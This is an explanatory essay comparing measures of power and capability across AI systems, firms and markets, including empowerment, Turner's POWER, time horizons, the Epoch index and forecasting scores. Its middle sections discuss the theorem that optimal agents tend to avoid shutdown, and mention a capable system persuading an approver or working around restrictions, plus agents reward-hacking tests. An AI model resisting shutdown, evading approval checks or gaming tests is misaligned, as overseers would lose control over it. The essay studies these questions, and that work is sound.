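The original measure also requires the agent to sense its effects. Someone who sends anonymous donations abroad and never hears what happened may save many lives, but this adds nothing to the donor's empowerment. That is reasonable if the measure is meant to guide an animal or a robot, which can only learn from what it senses, but less reasonable for judging how much a firm affects people it never hears from.

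In principle, the same measure applies to very different systems. Klyubin and colleagues gave the examples of money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium, all of which affect what the agent can do next.

But empowerment doesn't measure skill. A toddler and a novelist who each type ten letters on the same keyboard can both produce any of 26¹⁰ strings, which is 47 bits. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines "intelligence power" in almost the same way as empowerment, as the mutual information between an agent's possible actions and future observable states of the world. It argues that a high value requires a good model of the consequences of one's actions, and so a lot of computation. The toddler is a counterexample, because they have 47 bits without understanding language. Choosing a useful string requires such a model,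 but empowerment doesn't depend on whether any of the strings are useful.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) divides empowerment by the energy used, which gives bits per joule. This is a precise version of Yudkowsky's division by resources. It has the same weakness, because a light switch that uses almost no energy could score higher than a steelworks.

#### Options that nobody wants

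*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far empowerment can diverge from the ability to get what one wants. In its example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. A robot that doesn't know the goal can set up the controls in one of two ways.

In the first case, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the switches don't affect any of the four goals. In the second case, the switches are frozen and the person can reach whichever goal they like. There are only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or never reach any. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment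 would therefore choose the first case and make all four goals unreachable.

The paper compares empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham called *individual power*:

individual power = log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all goals g

C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, and ζ is a number greater than 1 that gives more weight to reliable success. In the example, the second set of controls gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and the first gives minus infinity because the sum is zero. If ζ is 2, one goal that the person is certain to achieve gives 0 bits, while two goals with a 50% chance each give −1 bit.

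This measure depends on how the person would actually behave, so skill counts. If one of the goals is to write a readable page, the novelist scores higher than the toddler. But someone must list the goals, and the formula weights them all equally.

Individual power can also be low because of ignorance. In another of the paper's examples, a person uses a panel with two controls to pursue a goal. They attain it 90% of the time and otherwise get nothing. If someone secretly swaps the controls, the person keeps getting the wrong outcome and never attains the goal. They still have as many options as before, and would succeed again if they learned about the swap.

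### Average success over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [V(s, R) − R(s)] over reward functions R

V(s, R) is the highest total reward any policy could obtain from state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The first factor converts the total into an average per step.

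Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its average reward is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3 on average, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers. With n such states to choose from, the agent's POWER is n ÷ (n + 1).

| States the agent can choose from | Empowerment, in bits | POWER |
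|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.99 |

The two measures give the same order here, but going from 5 options to 100 nearly triples empowerment and raises POWER by less than a fifth. The best of several options is usually already good, so adding more helps little.

The value of POWER depends on which reward functions the average includes, just as a general capability score depends on its task weights. Turner and colleagues note that if the only reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

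POWER also assumes that the agent plays perfectly, although an appendix to the paper relaxes this. A beginner and a champion who take over the same chess position have the same POWER, because the calculation uses the best possible moves. Empowerment is likewise calculated over every way of choosing actions, including ones the agent would never think of. Both measures therefore describe an agent's position and leave out its skill. A capability test is meant to measure skill by giving everyone the same position.

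Empowerment and POWER both fit markets badly. To calculate a prediction market's empowerment, we would have to decide what its actions are. If they are the traders' orders, we are measuring the traders' influence. If the action is the price, the formula assumes that something can set it freely, but then the price would no longer combine the traders' information. POWER also fits badly because the market as a whole has no reward to maximise. Firms fit better, because a board can choose between plans and observe the results, although perfect play would require every employee to carry out the best plan perfectly. Neither measure fits natural selection, because it makes no choices.

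### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues used POWER to study *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

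For example, suppose an agent can either let itself be shut down or stay on and later choose between outcomes B and C. If a reward function ranks shutdown highest of the three outcomes, swapping the rewards for shutdown and B makes B the best, and swapping the rewards for shutdown and C makes C the best. So for every reward function that favours shutdown, two others favour staying on. If we choose the three rewards at random from the same distribution, shutdown is the best outcome only a third of the time.

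The tendency depends on how much the agent cares about the future. In the paper's main example, an agent that cares only about the next reward is equally likely to move towards more options or fewer, because each path begins with a single state. The theorems also count reward functions, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. If they train an agent to shut down on request, reward functions that favour shutdown may be far more common among real agents than among all possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the theory from optimal policies to those that real systems learn.

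Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Arguments for catastrophe require the third claim, and Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it. Money, for example, would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

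A defender of the theorems can reply that a reward function is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. An agent that cares about the law as Thorstad does has a reward function that gives a low value to robbing banks. This reply is correct, but it means that we can't use the theorems to predict what a particular agent will do until we know something about its reward function.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow found that even if an agent's desires are random, rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and give it more choices later. He did not find a similar bias towards the other means that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists, such as acquiring resources.

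Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it always helps to predict behaviour, because we often can't say which of two positions gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. A mayor and a factory owner, for instance, control different things, and which position is more useful depends on what someone wants to do. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents that have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Someone who controlled everything could do whatever the mayor or the factory owner can, so that position would give them more power whatever their goals.

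Part of the disagreement comes from the word "power" itself. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three meanings:

- *Resource-control power* is control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. The US President has it, and so do the Federal Reserve and Goldman Sachs.
- *Goal-robust power* is being well placed to achieve one particular goal whatever happens. A traveller with money for a taxi has more of it than one who will miss a flight if the bus breaks down.
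- *Goal-agnostic power* is being well placed to achieve many different goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has.

POWER is a version of goal-agnostic power, while fears about AI mainly concern resource control. The two often go together, but not always. For example, the presidency gives someone enormous control over resources but would get in the way of a career in professional baseball. Levinstein and Rushing expect an advanced AI with goals to seek goal-robust power. They argue that whether this would lead it to seize resources depends on its goals, its abilities and what it starts with. An AI with no physical presence, for instance, might find it easier to trade with people than to take over from them.

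### Power over others, and power that nobody exercises

These measures concern the power to do things. The political scientist Robert Dahl was interested in power over people. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. One can express this as a difference between two probabilities:

power of A over B = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

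If a supplier has a 0.9 probability of cutting its prices when a supermarket demands it and a 0.2 probability otherwise, the supermarket's power over this decision is the difference, 0.7. Dahl described a bystander who silently commands the cars on a street to keep to the right. The drivers do so, but the bystander has no power over them because they would have done it anyway. The definition therefore requires a baseline, just as optimisation power does.

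Dahl also saw that an observer can mistake prediction for power. A senator who guesses how each vote will go and always joins the winning side will look influential in the voting record. Similarly, a prediction market that correctly forecast every vote in a parliament for ten years would be extremely capable at forecasting, but it would have no power over the votes if every legislator ignored it. A child who inherits a throne, by contrast, has great power but little capability.

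Dahl's definition needs an A who acts. Other social scientists describe *structural power*, which can affect what people do even if nobody gives an order or makes a threat. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave an example in *The Market as Prison* (1982). If a government passes a law that makes business less profitable, firms invest less and people lose their jobs. No one has to organise this as a punishment, because each firm is only looking after its own profits. Governments know this, so they may drop a proposed law before anyone complains.

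This describes markets better than empowerment or POWER does. One could estimate the size of a market's influence by adapting Dahl's formula. If a government would pass a new tax with a probability of 0.7 when investors can't move their money abroad, and 0.2 when they can, the freedom to move money lowers the probability by 0.5. The market has a large effect on the world, but it has no range of options to choose from. It can't, for example, decide to use its influence to get the government to build a park that investors don't care about.

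Institutions have some capability and some power. The managers of a central bank can choose an interest rate, and banks will respond. But much of the managers' influence comes from their office and stays with it when they leave. It also depends on other people continuing to accept the bank's decisions, so nobody can measure it by examining the bank alone. Gradual disempowerment is the concern that people could similarly lose power to AI systems, through many small transfers that no one planned.

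### Keeping the two apart for AI

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) revived Hanson's question in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay about advanced AI. He argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks political power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people cooperate, so training AI systems to be good at coding and other valuable tasks needn't give them much power.

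Patel adds that ability can benefit a society more than the person who has it. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects something similar with AI, with automated firms outcompeting other firms in ordinary capitalist ways rather than a single system outthinking everyone.

A reader replied that human groups need to combine the abilities of different people, and that power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. An AI could have both a physicist's understanding and a politician's social skills, and thousands of nearly identical copies could work together. This is a good reason not to assume AI systems will have the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as individual people. But it doesn't explain how the copies would get legal authority or public trust, which Patel considers the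 main sources of power.

Stating the resources only partly resolves the puzzle about Stalin. To compare his capability as a ruler with someone else's, we would ask what each could achieve in the same office. But Stalin had to gain that office first, which was itself a task at which his rivals failed. Systems differ in how capable they are of gaining resources, so a system's present power may be a poor guide to its later power. How much general intelligence helps a system gain resources is an empirical question, on which Katja Grace has collected evidence.

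Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a policy on this distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they want to stop increases in AI capability from turning into increases in AI power. They would keep people in control and limit what systems can do without permission, rather than rely on making arbitrarily powerful systems safe. For example, a company might let a very capable model draft payments but require an employee to approve them. A capable enough system might still persuade the employee or find a way around the restriction, so how well the policy works depends on how capable the system is at gaining power that nobody meant to give it.

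*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Efficacy* is an agent's ability to have a causal effect on its environment. It depends on how much the agent can control and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on the physical world. Connecting a model to a robot arm can raise the model's efficacy without changing its parameters. Efficacy covers an agent's means of acting, but it captures less of the social sources of power, such as allies, property and legal rights.

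A definition that combines skill and resources can be misread as describing skill alone, as happened in a dispute on an online forum. One participant used "superhuman strategic agent" to mean an agent better than the best groups of humans at taking strategic action in its actual situation. An AI sealed inside a perfect simulation would have no strategic power in this sense. An AI on a laptop would qualify only if it had enough resources to rival the most strategically capable human groups. Another participant had taken the term to mean better strategic reasoning, and objected that an agent with little money may not be very dangerous however well it plans. He agreed that a system with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do considerable damage.

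The broader definition makes such agents potentially dangerous almost by definition, and leaves open whether any AI would obtain the resources to become one. It also makes them hard to test for. A developer who examines a model in an isolated laboratory would find that it isn't strategically superhuman, however good its plans are. If someone later gave the same model a large budget and thousands of employees, it might qualify without having learned anything new. Before release, the developer could test how well the model plans with a stated budget, which would give some warning of what it might do with real money.

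## What do current AI capability scales measure, and could a firm or market be placed on them?

Two scales are prominent in public comparisons of AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports the length of tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. Both organisations designed their scales for AI models, so a firm or market can be placed on them only if it can attempt the same tasks and its result means the same thing as a model's.

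### Time horizons

A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a skilled person takes to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, at about 50 minutes.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on most of its tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours. A fourth person who gave up after 20 hours would not change the length.

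An AI agent then attempts each of more than 100 tasks six times. Reviewers check for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets a passing mark without really doing the task. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour task, 50% for an 8-hour task and 20% for a 32-hour task. If β were 0.5, its chance would be 80% on a 30-minute task. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability, so it is useful to look at the 80% horizon, which METR also publishes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks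 could distort the result. For the model with a β of 1, the 99% horizon would be about 5 minutes.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though readers often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an 8-hour task may take an agent much less than 8 hours. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so the 50% doesn't apply to each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

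By spring 2026, the test could no longer reliably measure the best models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about 19 times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic describes this as how long the model "could work", which is the misreading described above. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When it enlarged the task set in January, METR (2026) had already noted that few of the tasks were too hard for the newest models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

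The evidence can be thin even within the measurable range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting 1 to 4 hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

METR says that its human reference is closer to a new hire or a freelance contractor than to an experienced employee, because nobody taking the test knows the project beforehand. The tasks have clear goals that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. METR's follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), looked beyond the original software and research tasks. Horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed in length, and METR expects them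 to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

#### The horizon of a firm

A 50-person software company could take METR's test today. Its managers would give each task to a suitable employee, so the score would mostly show how good its specialists are and how well the managers choose among them.

The company's ability to divide a large job among many people would hardly count. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because people could easily solve them in parallel. The company could finish them in 20 working hours but would get no more credit than one employee who took half a year.

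To find the company's limit, testers would need long jobs whose parts depend on one another, such as replacing a bank's payment system. Nobody can time a single expert on a job that would take one person ten years. Testers could instead count the total hours a reference team needs, but a well-run team might need 20,000 hours and a badly run one 40,000. The job's measured length would then depend on how well the reference team coordinates, and coordination is part of what the test is supposed to measure.

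A prediction market has no time horizon. It can estimate how likely a payment system is to be ready by June, but it can't build it. Forecasting questions also don't get steadily harder with the time a person needs to work on them. Anyone can guess in a second whether a fair coin will land heads, and 100 hours of research won't improve the guess.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models are hard to compare because they often take different tests, and because a test stops being useful for comparison once they all score near 100%. Schools have a similar problem when students take different exams. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, solves this by estimating the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together.

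Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to AI. Their formula for the expected score of a model on a benchmark, or standard test, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models with capabilities near D. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of understanding ambiguous pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so the formula gives expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

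An invented case shows how the method compares models that have no test in common.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | not taken |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not taken | 50% |

With a slope of 1, the formula rearranges to C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the old model's capability is ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1, and the middle model's is about 2. The middle model scored 27% on the hard test, which puts its capability 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3, which is 2 units above the old model's.

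Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values that came closest to fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's method now also gives a range of plausible values for each model.

Like utility, the index has an arbitrary zero and unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, so its lead over GPT-5 is 80% as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score is also 11% higher than GPT-5's, but because the zero is arbitrary, this does not mean it is 11% more capable.

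How much a one-point rise in the index changes a model's expected score also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. If a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on the steeper benchmark and from 39% to 59% on the other.

One way to interpret the scores is to translate them into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that this formula fitted METR's results well:

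time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, reasonably close to METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. The two scales therefore show much of the same difference between models. But both numbers tend to rise with each new generation, so they would correlate somewhat even if they measured different abilities.

#### The weights in the index

The index still has the problem of choosing task weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weights therefore depend partly on which benchmarks researchers found convenient to build.

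A high score on those benchmarks does not guarantee good work elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Does one factor explain the differences?

The formula implies that if one model has a higher C than another, its expected score is higher on every benchmark. An agent, a firm and a market would rarely rank in the same order on every benchmark, but AI models come surprisingly close to doing so. A single number per model explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

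The exceptions differ by developer. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected at fixing software and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. They cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two factors explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. Such differences can change the order of the top models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

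The way companies develop models may contribute a lot to the strength of the first factor. A new generation usually gets more data, more computing and better training methods at once, which improves nearly all its scores. The factor describes how AI models differ from one another, so it might not appear in a population that also includes people, firms and markets. Researchers have run separate experiments on whether human groups have a general factor of their own.

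People already fit poorly on the single scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human baselines to the index, and cautions that a model at the "Domain Expert" level matches experts only on particular sets of closed-ended questions. If a person beats a model on visual puzzles and the model beats the person on graduate-level chemistry, the formula gets one of the results wrong, because it predicts that whichever has the higher C will do better on both.

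A firm could take most of these benchmarks, since they consist of written questions or computer tasks with known answers. A market could take some of them. For a multiple-choice question, an exchange could offer a contract on each option and count the option with the highest price as the market's answer. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a market with four such scores would meet this condition. The index would summarize those four tests fairly but would be misleading about other tasks. For example, its formula would predict a score for the market on software repair, which a market cannot attempt.

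### Ability profiles

Lexin Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe, a system that gives a model a profile of abilities instead of one score. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that an average score assumes a system will face the same conditions in use as in the test. General-purpose models face different conditions because people keep finding new uses for them. An average is also of little use for predicting which new tasks a model will fail.

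ADeLe uses 18 scales for what a task demands, such as knowledge or reasoning. Raters score each question on every scale. An AI system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which its success rate falls to one half. A time horizon is defined similarly, with task length in place of demand.

Suppose a question about a rare disease requires level 4 knowledge and level 2 reasoning. A model with level 3 knowledge and level 5 reasoning will probably get it wrong because it doesn't know enough about the disease. A single score, such as an average, would hide this gap, because the model's average of 4 is higher than the question's average of 3.

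Profiles also have an advantage for comparing different kinds of system because their levels come from the content of the questions, not from how other systems performed. Adding 100 firms to ADeLe would not change the demand levels, whereas adding them to an item-response model could change the estimated difficulty of every test, and so the scores of the AI models too.

For a firm, testers would have to decide whether "knowledge" means everything its employees know or only what reaches the person who answers. The second definition is fairer, since a firm gets little benefit from an expert nobody consults. Testers would probably also want a new scale for how many people must coordinate their work. Many scales would be blank in a market's profile, which is more informative than scoring them zero, because readers could take a zero to mean that the market tried and failed.

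### Computing and text prediction as substitutes

All these scales require testing a finished system. A regulator may prefer a number that developers know before training ends and can't easily dispute. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as high-impact. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

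Training compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations to reach would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later and 2.8 × 10²³ after two years, well below the EU threshold. The estimate is very uncertain, with results ranging from no fall to a fiftyfold one. But if the central figure is roughly right, a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher capability each year, and a model with a given dangerous ability can soon fall below it.

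In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and far fewer for many of them. By that count, most of these models fall below California's threshold.

Kaplan's main subject is a different substitute, *pretraining loss*, which is a language model's average surprise at the next piece of text after the first stage of training:

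loss = the average of −log P(next word or word-fragment, given the text so far)

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on loss (where lower is better) and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

But later training can greatly improve a model without changing this number. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the figures Kaplan gave for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

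| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by 15.5 points. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. (The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's index includes many internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.)

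Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. To set limits on development, he would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. A computing threshold is likewise more defensible as a reason to examine a model than as a measure of what it can do. European officials have also looked for more direct methods, as in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), published by the EU's Joint Research Centre.

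For a firm, the nearest equivalent of training compute might be its payroll or its employees' years of education, and for a market it might be the money traders have staked. These inputs are poor guides to capability even when comparing one firm with another, and there is no sensible way to convert years of education into arithmetic operations, the unit of training compute.

Loss extends much more naturally, at least to markets. Instead of predicting the next word, a market predicts election results, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the price it gave to each actual winner. A market that priced a winner at 63 cents has a loss of 0.67 bits on that election. The same formula can score a person or a language model, provided they all answer the same questions at the same time. It can score a firm only if the firm states probabilities, and the score would not measure whether the firm can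 build a hospital.

### Capability per dollar

Another approach fixes the standard of performance and measures what it costs:

cost of score s at time t = the lowest average cost per question of any system that scores at least s at that time

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, applied this to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that the cost of a given score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

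The cost in that example fell 750-fold in 18 months, whereas a steady rate of 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold. The rate varied widely over time and between tasks. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the average fall at about 47% a quarter. *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that costs fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. On some tasks, the cost stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that Epoch AI tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years.

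Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. They add that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. The price of reaching the best score can therefore rise even as earlier scores get cheaper.

Cost is the easiest of these measures to apply to a firm, because the firm only has to answer the questions and charge for them. Suppose a team of scientists scores 75% on GPQA Diamond for $40 a question. GPT-5.6 Luna would be 100,000 times cheaper. This would be a good reason to use the model for such questions, but it wouldn't show that the scientists are less capable. They may be able to design an experiment that the model can't design to the required standard at any price.

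The prices also cover different things. The scientists' fee has to cover salaries, rent and profit. A model's price per question may not recover the cost of training it. In a prediction market, a sponsor might pay a $50,000 subsidy while traders, hoping to profit, spend far more on their own research. The subsidy is the right figure for the sponsor's cost, but it understates the cost to society.

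### Running the test on a firm

Before a 50-person firm takes any of these tests, the testers have to decide whether its staff may use AI models. If they may, the firm could match a model's score on most benchmarks by copying the model's answers, so the testers would also need a score for the staff working without AI.

The contributions of staff and AI are harder to separate in a firm's ordinary work than on a set of test questions. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

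It is harder to define who belongs to a market than who belongs to a firm. A firm can send the same 50 people to every test, but traders choose which questions to trade on, so the group that prices an election may have few members in common with the group that prices a drug trial. Testers could restrict trading to a fixed panel, but the market would then lose one of its usual advantages, which is that people with relevant knowledge can join when they see a chance to profit.

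Software firms can already be compared fairly with AI agents. A tester could give several 50-person firms and a team of AI agents the same specification, a budget of $500,000 each and one month, then run hidden tests on the programs they deliver. The results would rank them on that job only. Building a scale as METR does, with six attempts at each of 100 tasks, would cost up to $300 million for each firm or team of agents.

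## How do people, groups, markets and AI systems compare on the same task?

Researchers have given the same task to very different systems in several experiments. The results are easiest to trust when every system produces the same kind of answer, works from the same information and has the same budget. Forecasting comes closest to meeting these conditions, because a person, a crowd, a market and a language model can all produce a probability for an event, and anyone can later check whether it happened.

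### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = the average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A market that prices a candidate at 63 cents scores (0.63 − 1)², or 0.14, if the candidate wins and 0.40 if the candidate loses. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

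A low score may only mean that the questions were easy. Suppose it rains on 3 days out of 10. A forecaster who says 30% every day scores 0.21 without knowing anything about any particular day. A second forecaster says 60% on five days, three of which turn out wet, and 0% on the five others, which stay dry. That forecaster scores 0.12. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard formula that separates the reasons for such a difference:

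Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the mismatch between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so lower is better, and it is 0 for both forecasters. *Resolution* measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second. *Uncertainty* depends only on the questions and is 0.21 for both. Two systems' raw scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions.

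Li and colleagues gave six language models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without news or market prices. On the questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Answering every question with the overall share that resolved "yes" would have scored 0.216, and the smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234. The training data of some Claude models ran past mid-2025, so they may have seen some of the answers, which makes their small lead less impressive. But the newest of these models is about a year old, and none could search the web, whereas AI forecasting systems now do much more than predict from memory.

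### AI systems and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a benchmark called ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the institute generates the other half from data series such as share prices.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* ranked superforecasters ahead of every model. By July 2026, several AI systems had matched them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test for a difference in accuracy between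 this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap this large would often arise by chance if they were equally accurate. That doesn't prove they are equally accurate, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

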